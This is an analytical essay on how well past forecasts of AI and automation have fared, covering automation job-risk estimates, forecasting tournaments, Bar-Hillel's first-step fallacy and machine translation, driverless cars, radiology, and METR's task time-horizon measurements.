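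Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent was an estimate of the jobs computers could technically replace, not a forecast of unemployment. They wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". But they weakened this disclaimer by adding that computers were likely to take over the high-probability occupations "relatively soon", and many readers ignored the disclaimer. *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, treats the number as a prediction that those jobs would probably disappear within 20 years.

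The forecast did badly at predicting job losses. Coelli and Borland found that employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 per cent between 2013 and 2018, and by 10.9 per cent in the others. The number of personal care aides, a high-risk occupation, nearly doubled to over two million. In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, an OECD study of 21 countries over about a decade, high-risk jobs grew by 6 per cent and low-risk jobs by 18 per cent.

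The scores are slightly better at ranking which jobs would grow more slowly. Coelli and Borland found that occupations with higher automation probabilities tended to grow less. But once they accounted for whether a job was routine and whether it was manual, a distinction economists had been using for a decade, the scores added almost nothing.

The latest check, *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), reports that between 2019 and 2024 employment fell by an average of 3 per cent in high-risk occupations and 6 per cent in moderate-risk ones. Chicago Fed slides on the same work show a rise of 1.9 per cent in the low-risk group. These averages are fragile because they cover only 70 occupations, which the researchers picked for being especially suited or unsuited to AI assistance, and small occupations appear to count as much as large ones. Employment fell by 51 per cent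 among telemarketers and rose by 131 per cent among fashion models. Without fashion models, the high-risk average would be a fall of about 6 per cent, the same as for moderate risk.

None of these checks measures what Frey and Osborne were trying to estimate: what machines would be able to do. In some areas, they underestimated this. They expected the difficulty of creative and social work to limit automation, but Broady and colleagues argue that generative AI has overcome much of that difficulty in creative work and some of it in social work. Writing, editing and programming are now among the activities where AI helps most. Even so, employment in the occupations best suited to AI assistance grew by 4 per cent from 2019 to 2024. That period ended before agents were widely used, so the growth may not last.

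Frey still defended the estimate seven years after it appeared, telling the New Statesman it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". By then the OECD had put the share of American jobs at high risk at only 10 per cent. The forecast's two-decade window runs from 2013 to 2033.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. One way to qualify as a superforecaster is to finish in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a given year, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes a later survey by the institute.

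The participants answered 172 questions, mostly by giving probabilities. By September 2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38. A single probability is rarely right or wrong by itself, since events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. The scoring therefore looks at how much probability people gave to what actually happened. For four results in AI, Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives these figures:

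| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The best score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

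The superforecasters assigned these outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. Both groups underestimated AI every time, and the superforecasters did worse despite having the best general forecasting records.

The same improvements in language models led to all four results, so the results are better evidence of one large surprise than of four separate ones. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'.

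The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, but the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. These forecasters evidently had no general tendency to overestimate or underestimate new technology.

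Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. Even so, the results suggest that extending a trend is not an obvious mistake.

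In surveys, AI researchers have predicted some milestones too late and others too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the milestones in a 2016 survey with what had happened since. In 2022, computers matched people at transcribing speech in many accents, four years before the researchers' median date. The researchers had also expected a computer to handle telephone banking as well as a person by 2022, but Asterisk judged that this had not happened.

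The institute's newer forecasts are too recent to score. In June 2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported when people expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The same kinds of forecaster underestimated AI in 2022, but they were predicting results on a fixed set of exam questions, which is a much narrower target than every office job. We can't tell from those errors how much earlier the new dates should be.

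### Which past forecasts count?

A common way to judge a new forecast is to find a group of similar past forecasts and ask how they turned out. The group is called a reference class. The record looks very different depending on which one a person picks:

| Reference class | How the forecasts did |
|---|---|
| All 100 of Kahn and Wiener's innovations | About 45% accurate |
| Only those in computers and communication | About 80% accurate |
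| Predictions of human-level AI that had come due by 2012 | All failed |
| The four AI results in the 2022 tournament | Both groups expected too little |
| The hydrogen and carbon-removal questions in the same tournament | Both groups expected too much |
| The 47 per cent, read as a forecast of job losses | High-risk jobs grew from 2013 to 2018 |

People can choose the third row to dismiss a forecast about AI or the fourth to support it. Arguing that a new forecast is too optimistic because past ones were is therefore weak without a reason to group it with the failures. Even a good reference class provides only a starting probability. If a forecaster is 90 per cent sure of something but similar forecasts have come true 45 per cent of the time, the forecaster has good reason to be much less sure. The forecast is still nearly as likely to be right as wrong before anyone considers the evidence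 for it.

The best reason to group two forecasts together is that they depend on the same kind of progress. Armstrong and Sotala separate progress that comes from a lot of work and money, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea, which they hardly predict at all. The trend in computing is a fair guide to progress in proving large programs correct if that takes only more training and more attempts, but it is much less useful if a new idea is needed.

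EUISS argues that it is harder to foresee what people will do with a machine than what the machine can do. It gives the example of Concorde, which flew very well but did not make enough money. Keynes, too, was right about output but wrong about how many hours people would work. Simon was an exception, because he was far more wrong about the machines than about the jobs.

Kleppmann's forecast covers both automatic proof and the adoption of verification. The scored forecasts closest to his claim about proof are the recent ones about AI, which were too low, although they concerned benchmark scores and not reliability on long proofs. The tournament's AI results help very little in judging whether programmers and their employers will take up verification.

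## When did success on easy cases mislead AI researchers?

Since the 1960s, sceptics have explained AI's failed forecasts by the first-step fallacy. After an early success, people assume that more work of the same kind will finish the job, but the rest turns out to be a different problem. The man who named the fallacy had spent years watching computers fail to translate Russian.

### Doing it badly and doing it well

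Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist, joined MIT in 1951 to find out whether computers could translate. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he came to think that getting a computer to do something new badly is usually a much smaller step than getting it to go from doing it badly to doing it properly. People who see a computer do something badly for the first time tend to assume that it will do it properly if they just wait.

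At a conference in 1967, Bar-Hillel used chess as his example, saying that a computer that plays the first six or seven moves well won't necessarily play the rest of the game well. The day before, Seymour Papert of MIT had told the same audience about a program by his colleague Richard Greenblatt that played like a talented person with two years' experience. Bar-Hillel admitted that he seemed to have been wrong, and later went to MIT to play the program himself. It answered each move within a second or so, always by the book, until he got bored and deliberately made an inferior tenth move. The program then took a minute and a half to reply, and its move was so bad that he was clearly going to win.

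The opening was easy because chess players had already worked out the good moves and written them down, so Bar-Hillel was right that a good opening proved very little. Yet thirty years after the conference, a computer beat the world champion using a far faster and better-tuned version of the same basic approach, searching through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who made the phrase "first-step fallacy" famous, writes in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) that first-step thinking "has the idea of a successful last step built in", and that climbing a hill does not guarantee reaching the sky. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared AI researchers' claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, repeats the comparison and applies it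 to the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3, which people had described as first steps towards general intelligence. She thinks such systems fall short of general intelligence mostly because they lack common sense.

Dreyfus makes a much stronger claim than Bar-Hillel. He says there is no reason to think that AI researchers are making progress towards AI, or that AI is even possible. The analogy of a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon makes this sound obvious only because we already know how tall trees are and how far away the moon is, whereas nobody had comparable measurements for AI.

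### Sixty sentences of Russian

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which printed them in English. The story made the front pages the next day. Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that machine translation has probably never had such widespread publicity since.

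The system, which IBM had developed with Georgetown University, had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings. The rules dealt with word order, choices between meanings, and words to add or leave out. For example, the Russian stem "ugl" can mean "angle" or "coal", so the program checked the ending and printed "angle" for "ugla" and "coal" for "uglya". Russian also puts the words for "major general" the other way round, as "gyeneral mayor". The dictionary entry for "mayor" carried a code number that made the program check for a matching code on an earlier word. If it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order.

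Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown's language institute, and his colleague Paul Garvin chose the sentences, most of them from organic chemistry. Hutchins has collected 65 from newspaper reports and later papers. Of these, 47 use one of four verbs (prepare, obtain, produce and determine), in sentences such as "They produce starch out of potatoes" and "They produce alcohol out of potatoes". None is a question or contains "not". Reporters preferred to quote livelier ones, such as "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning".

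Dostert forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" computers might well be translating in important fields and several languages, though he said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. He also estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. According to Chemical & Engineering News (1954), he thought that as many as 100 rules might cover scientific and technical literature in general.

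That estimate was far too low. Dostert expected that making the dictionary 80 times as long, from 250 words to 20,000, would take about 17 times as many rules. But the number of word pairs that could appear in the same sentence and affect each other's translation grows more than 6,000-fold, from about 31,000 to about 200 million. Most pairs cause no trouble, and in 1954 Dostert and Garvin could write a rule for each pair that did because they had picked the sentences themselves. Asia Times also blames the favourable choice of sentences for creating illusions about what the system could do.

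Machine translation research then attracted more money and people. Bar-Hillel estimated that the field had the equivalent of about three full-time workers worldwide in 1952, on about $10,000 a year, and 200 to 250 in 1958, on about $3 million. He visited almost all the main American groups in autumn 1958. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) concluded that researchers had solved many problems but "just the simplest ones", and that the few remaining were "very hard indeed".

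### The box in the pen

An appendix to that survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), contains the best-known argument against machine translation. In its example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or a playpen. English speakers choose the playpen without noticing the ambiguity, because they know that a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. No dictionary contained that fact, and Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out the meaning.

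The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested that a program could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word from enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they bring their own knowledge to the text. A program that translates "pen" into French as "plume", the writing kind, whenever "inkstand" is nearby will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right. It will make a mistake on "The inkstand was in the pen", where the pen is an enclosure. The neighbouring words are the same in both sentences, so the program would also need information about which object fits inside the other.

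Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone should give the machine the knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia and even that would not be enough. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on forever. People work out such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a computer do the same.

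He didn't know how often such sentences came up in practice, and was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as they came up sometimes, a person would have to check the output, so his argument was mainly about reliability. He also warned against systems that always print a smooth, confident translation and get about 95 per cent of sentences right, because readers would have few clues about which ones were wrong. The dangerous errors in the Galois experiment with Claude Code were similar, since the flawed proofs passed the checker and looked fine.

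Bar-Hillel also explained why the remaining work looked smaller than it was. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have about twelve with more than one possible English translation, which together allow tens of thousands of English versions. A program that settles all but four of those words, and leaves three options for each of the four, cuts the number to 81. That eliminates more than 99 per cent of the versions, but a third of the ambiguous words, the hardest ones, are still unresolved. He thought that real systems left at least five or six unresolved. He wrote that the last 20 per cent of the work would take many times the effort of the first 80, and that a few per cent would remain out of reach.

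Masterman (1959), answering an earlier version of the argument, called it "all but self-refuting" because English speakers did not understand the test sentence either. She added that, given the odd assumptions needed to make sense of the sentence, a program based on a thesaurus would do well. She had a point about the sentence, since few people call a playpen a pen, but the argument doesn't depend on it. *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962) gives another example, the phrase "slow neutrons and protons". A physicist can usually tell whether the protons are slow too, but a computer of the time could not.

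The same article compares the costs of human and machine translation. In its example, a person translates a page of Russian science for £2, a machine charges about the same, and a hundred scientists read the result. Each scientist needs six minutes to read the human translation and twelve to read the machine's. This assumption favours the machine, because one report had put the ratio of reading times at four to one. The machine saves two hours of translating but adds ten hours of reading. At Bar-Hillel's £1 an hour for a scientist's time, even a free machine would lose money once more than twenty people had read the page.

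In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, came to much the same conclusion, reporting "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Government agencies had spent about $20 million on the research by then. Most of the funding then disappeared, and American work on machine translation nearly stopped for over a decade.

### How computers learned to translate

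Rule-based translation never disappeared completely. One such system, SYSTRAN, has been used since the 1960s, mostly by people who only need the gist. But adding more rules did not solve Bar-Hillel's problem.

Around 1990, researchers at IBM took a huge collection of text that people had already translated, the debates of the Canadian parliament in English and French, and had a computer estimate how likely each word was to be the translation of another. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, compare this method with a rule-based system using the sentences "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A rule-based system may well translate "duck" as the bird. In their made-up example, a statistical system finds "football" nearby and gives the French verb for ducking a probability of 0.9 and the bird 0.1. This adds probabilities to Weaver's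 idea about neighbouring words, and it works surprisingly often, but a system that only counts neighbours would still confuse the two inkstand sentences.

The big web translators began switching to neural networks in 2016. A modern network turns each word into a list of numbers, then adjusts the list according to the other words in the passage and their order, so "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" give different results. During training it learns how much weight to give each of the other words. Nobody has to write Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia, because a network trained on enough text learns a great deal about toy boxes and pens from what people write, including what usually goes inside what. LLMs now routinely handle sentences like his. In 2021 Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for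 machines.

Dostert had expected to wait three to five years, but it took about sixty. The new method needed more computing power and digital text than anyone had in 1960. Bar-Hillel was right that rules would not produce good translations. He was also right for decades that a person needed to check the result, which is still sensible for a contract or the instructions on a medicine. But he was wrong to rule out every "imaginable" program. In 1962 he called speculation about using learning machines for translation premature, which it was, but learning machines eventually solved the problem.

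### Blocks on a table

Around 1970 Terry Winograd of MIT wrote a program that took typed orders in ordinary English, such as a request to pick up a red block, and carried them out in a simulated world of coloured blocks. It could also answer questions about what it had done. Winograd succeeded by reducing his ambitions, as Forbes puts it, and working in a closed world. The program had a complete list of the objects in that world and of everything that could happen to them. Words were rarely ambiguous because there was so little for them to refer to.

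Other programs of the time planned how to stack blocks. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British government and blamed much of the disappointment in the field on the "combinatorial explosion", the enormous growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. Three labelled blocks can be arranged on a table, singly or in stacks, in 13 ways. Ten blocks can be arranged in about 59 million ways, and twenty in more than 300 billion billion. A computer that checked a billion arrangements a second would check every arrangement of ten blocks in a fraction of a second but need about 10,000 years for twenty. A computer ten times as fast could not handle even one more block in the same time. The review was harsh, and British funding for AI fell sharply.

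But a child can rearrange twenty blocks by putting them all on the table and then building the new stacks from the bottom up. That takes at most two moves per block, so never more than forty, though it may not be the shortest way. The explosion was a real obstacle to trying every possibility, but a better method could avoid it. Chess programs got round much of it by ignoring most lines of play. Talking about the world outside the blocks was harder, and programs only became good at it with LLMs, about fifty years later and by a completely different method.

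Some researchers had expected AI to be difficult. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) accepts that the Dreyfus brothers' history of the field was roughly correct, but says he had considered AI a difficult scientific problem since 1958, when he proposed giving programs common sense.

### Driverless cars

In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA offered a million dollars for a vehicle that could drive itself about 140 miles across the Mojave Desert. No entrant got further than eight miles. A year later five vehicles completed a similar course. It had no pedestrians or ordinary traffic, and the organisers supplied the route as a list of coordinates.

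Forecasts for ordinary roads soon followed, many of them for 2020. Mitchell quotes a prediction in a 2015 Guardian headline that readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020, and one from Business Insider in 2016 that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by then. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million self-driving cars within a year, but neither his forecast nor the earlier ones came true.

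Starting with simple cases and working up is often a good strategy. Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* gives the example of learning to walk on a hard floor before trying sand or ice. The strategy works badly when the hard cases are "long-tailed", meaning that each is extremely rare but together they are common. Suppose a car can meet 10,000 kinds of strange situation, each once every 10 million miles on average. It will meet a strange situation about every 1,000 miles. After a million miles of testing it will have seen only about 10 per cent of the kinds, so about nine in ten of the strange situations it meets next will be new. Seeing 95 per cent of the kinds takes about 30 million miles. This resembles Bar-Hillel's last 20 per cent, except that here enough additional testing does work.

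Waymo, which began as Google's driverless car project, has been testing on public roads for more than fifteen years. In 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. Its cars now give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

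Driverless cars still encounter unusual situations that they handle badly. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

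The first public self-driving service came fifteen years after cars succeeded in the desert, and service on freeways is still not fully available. Progress came both from neural networks, which made cars much better at recognising what was around them, and from the enormous number of miles the companies drove.

### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that neural networks would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

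Programs had become good at reading images because the question for each image was fixed and researchers had large collections labelled with the answers. Radiologists also compare a scan with the patient's history, advise other doctors and carry out procedures. In May 2025 The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

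He may be right about that. The number of radiologists doesn't show how well a program reads scans, just as job growth after 2013 didn't show whether Frey and Osborne were right about what computers would be able to do. But it does show that the 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was bad. Nine years later hospitals still wanted more of them, and no program that could read an image could yet do the whole job.

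### How much does an early success prove?

Suppose someone thinks a new method has a one in three chance of eventually doing the whole job, and its inventors then give an impressive demonstration. A method that will eventually work might have a 90 per cent chance of producing such a demonstration. If the inventors chose the examples, a method that will get stuck might still have a 60 per cent chance. The demonstration should then raise the estimated chance of success from 33 per cent to only 43. If outsiders had chosen the examples, and a method that will get stuck had only a 10 per cent chance of passing, the estimate should rise to 82 per cent.

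The numbers are invented, but in both cases the chance that the method will solve the hard cases goes up. Success on easy cases is weak evidence that a method will also solve hard ones, and never evidence against it. Someone who expects a plateau needs a separate reason to believe there is an obstacle.

*The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), a long and very rude reply to Dreyfus's early papers, makes a similar objection. One of its better points is that Dreyfus could not imagine how a particular algorithm would work, and took this as a reason to believe that no algorithm could do the job. Bar-Hillel reasoned the same way when he used the word "imaginable". Papert's own record was no better, given what he had said about Greenblatt's chess program.

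Bar-Hillel supported his accusation of a fallacy with a sentence that the existing methods would get wrong. He explained what knowledge they lacked and showed why looking at more neighbouring words would not supply it. Anyone could check this, and he was right about the methods of 1960. His argument was a good reason to expect rule-based translation to plateau, but a poor reason to expect the same of all future methods, because a different method could get the knowledge from somewhere else.

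Bergstrom and West use the argument against LLMs in *The First-Step Fallacy*. In their online course, they mock people who admit that LLMs can't yet do maths or write good scientific papers but insist that they will only get better. They are right that recent progress doesn't make further progress inevitable, but their maths example soon became outdated. The course includes a web search from January 2025, and in July 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI has advanced much further in maths since then.

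Bergstrom and West give separate reasons to expect an obstacle, including that rare events are missing from the training data. They quote the example of a self-driving car that hits an overturned truck. The freeway closures show that this problem is serious, but Waymo's crash figures suggest that a system can become very useful before anyone solves it completely.

Another problem is model collapse. If developers train a model on the output of an earlier model, and repeat this many times, the output gets steadily worse, like a photocopy of a photocopy. In an illustration that Bergstrom and West reproduce, handwritten digits turn into similar-looking blurs after 30 rounds. They say this would not be a serious problem if developers could identify machine-made text and discard it. Formal proofs are easier to filter, because a proof assistant rejects invalid ones whether a person or a machine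 wrote them. But it can't reject a proof that is valid but useless, so a model could still produce thousands of dull variations on the same theorem.

Mitchell's examples show how hard it is to spot a false first step when it happens. Watson and GPT-3 attracted the same kind of praise, but Watson did not lead to general AI, while the LLMs of 2026 descend from GPT-3 and similar systems. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, a 2021 reply to Mitchell, argued that GPT-3 was already far less narrow than a chess program. It also pointed out that even game-playing methods had transferred to some extent, since DeepMind moved quickly from AlphaGo, which played only Go, to MuZero, which learned several games. The reviewer agreed that people often see an advance as less narrow than it is.

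Sceptics sometimes use a more general rule about what will stay hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement was difficult or impossible. The idea that what is hard for humans is easy for machines, and vice versa, is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has had a billion years to perfect our senses and movements, while abstract thought is recent and seems difficult only because we are bad at it.

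The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, points out that nobody has ever tested the paradox, which holds that tasks hard for people are easy for machines and vice versa. A test would require taking a broad sample of tasks and measuring how hard each one is for people and for machines. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them. They ignore thousands that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and thousands that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. If a sample had 100 tasks of each kind (easy for both, hard for both, hard only for people and hard only for machines), difficulty for people would not predict difficulty for machines. If the first two groups were left out, the paradox would look like a perfect law.

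Moravec's paradox has also led to bad predictions. Recognising objects was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines until about 2012, when neural networks suddenly became much better at it. Most of the scientific ideas behind neural networks already existed when Moravec published his book. The breakthrough came once researchers ran them on graphics chips, which do many calculations at once.

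Narayanan thinks many AI researchers have made the opposite mistake. They assumed that because computers are good at chess, reasoning in general must be easy for them, and so they expected too much in law and science. He suggests that one limit may be the lack of a reliable way to check answers. A chess program can play millions of games and get each result immediately, but there is no such quick way to tell which of a program's legal arguments are good. If he is right, proving that a program meets its specification is more like chess, and deciding what the specification should say is more like law.

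## Do gains on easy tasks predict gains on hard ones in today's models?

Bar-Hillel judged a chess program by its opening and a bad tenth move. Researchers can now test each new model on hundreds of tasks, from ones that take a person a few seconds to ones that take days. They can measure how quickly success falls as tasks get harder, and whether models that improve on easy tasks also improve on hard ones.

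### Small errors over many steps

A model can do well on short tasks and badly on long ones because errors accumulate. Suppose a task has n steps, each step independently succeeds with probability p, and one mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of finishing is then p^n. A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right would finish 90 per cent of ten-step tasks but only 37 per cent of hundred-step tasks.

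Now suppose a new model gets 99.9 per cent of steps right. Its score rises from 90 to 99 per cent on ten-step tasks, and from almost zero to 37 per cent on thousand-step tasks. The length of task it finishes half the time grows tenfold, from 69 steps to 693. If hard tasks are just longer versions of easy ones, a small gain on easy tasks predicts a large gain on hard ones.

But a hard task may include a step that the model can't do at all. If one step in a thousand needs an idea the model never produces, making the other 999 more reliable won't let it complete the task.

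Checking also lowers the error rate, from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent if a checker catches nine in ten wrong steps and the agent corrects them. This is why an agent that makes a mistake in a machine-checked proof usually only has to try again.

### How long a task can a model finish?

The evaluation group METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, so the horizon is not the time an agent can work alone, though people often read it that way.

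METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. Each model then gets six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

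Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of t, this is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs between 0 and 1. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon has a 50 per cent chance of completing a 12-hour task and an 80 per cent chance of completing a three-hour one.

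METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. A post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that they grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model based on which of its own attempts succeed) used a sizeable share of computing budgets.

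That slowdown had not arrived by November 2026. METR published its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is still about a tenfold increase a year.

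Time horizons have grown faster than some well-informed people expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too cautious.

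The hour estimates are very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To find where a model's success rate drops to half, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and the newest models still failed relatively few. In March, METR (2026) analysed its own assumptions and judged the choice of tasks to be the largest source of uncertainty. No task in the collection was over 30 hours long. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, though their human times are estimates.

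METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, all the horizons are too, and they still double just as often. An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would also distort the growth rate. For example, METR may have hired better people for its harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

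A tenfold increase in time horizon is also harder at some points on the scale than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, whereas METR assumes that it rises by the same amount with each doubling. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A model that reached this range could lengthen its horizon quickly with little extra ability. Outside the range, METR's assumption is close to correct, so growth from one hour to many is better evidence of real improvement.

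### What a model does reliably

A program that works half the time is no use for most purposes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from the 50 per cent horizon to stricter ones. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The failure rate per minute is the hazard rate, and the 50 per cent horizon is then a half-life:

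chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Setting the chance to 0.8 and solving for t gives 0.32h, so the 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. The 99 per cent horizon is about 1.4 per cent of the 50 per cent horizon. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours would reach 80 per cent reliability on tasks of up to about 13 hours, and 99 per cent on tasks of up to about 35 minutes.

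Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. According to Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, another analyst had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success is 2^(−(t/h)^k). When k is 1, the failure rate is constant and the curve is the same as before. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. Every model had a k below 1, usually around 0.6, while the figure for people was about 0.37. For an agent and a person with the same 50 per cent horizon, these values give:

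| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundredth of the horizon | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon itself | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The revision improves the outlook for very long tasks but worsens it for short tasks that need near-certain success. With k at 0.6, the 99 per cent horizon of the 40-hour model falls from about 35 minutes to about two minutes. Nobody knows whether the lower figure is right. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and gives 99 per cent horizons about twenty times as long as the Weibull curve does. Ord concludes that 99 per cent horizons, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

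METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. It expects them to grow at a similar rate to the 50 per cent horizon. The Weibull results support this, because the shape parameter, k, has hardly changed as models have improved. If k stays at 0.6, the 99 per cent horizon will remain the same tiny fraction of the 50 per cent horizon, and both will double at the same rate.

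The failure rate can fall over the course of a task even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a 50 per cent chance of failure per hour and the other half have none. An agent will complete 75 per cent of one-hour tasks, 62.5 per cent of two-hour tasks and 56 per cent of three-hour tasks. The apparent failure rate drops from 25 per cent in the first hour to 17 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third, although the hourly risk for each task stays the same.

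METR's results for GPT-5 look more like this mixture than like random failure. The model had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, which were the only tasks where trying again could help. If each attempt had been a coin toss, all six attempts at a task would have had the same result on only about 3 per cent of tasks, but METR found this on about two-thirds. Some two-hour tasks were easy for GPT-5 and others were beyond it, for reasons that had little to do with their length.

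### Does one ability explain most scores?

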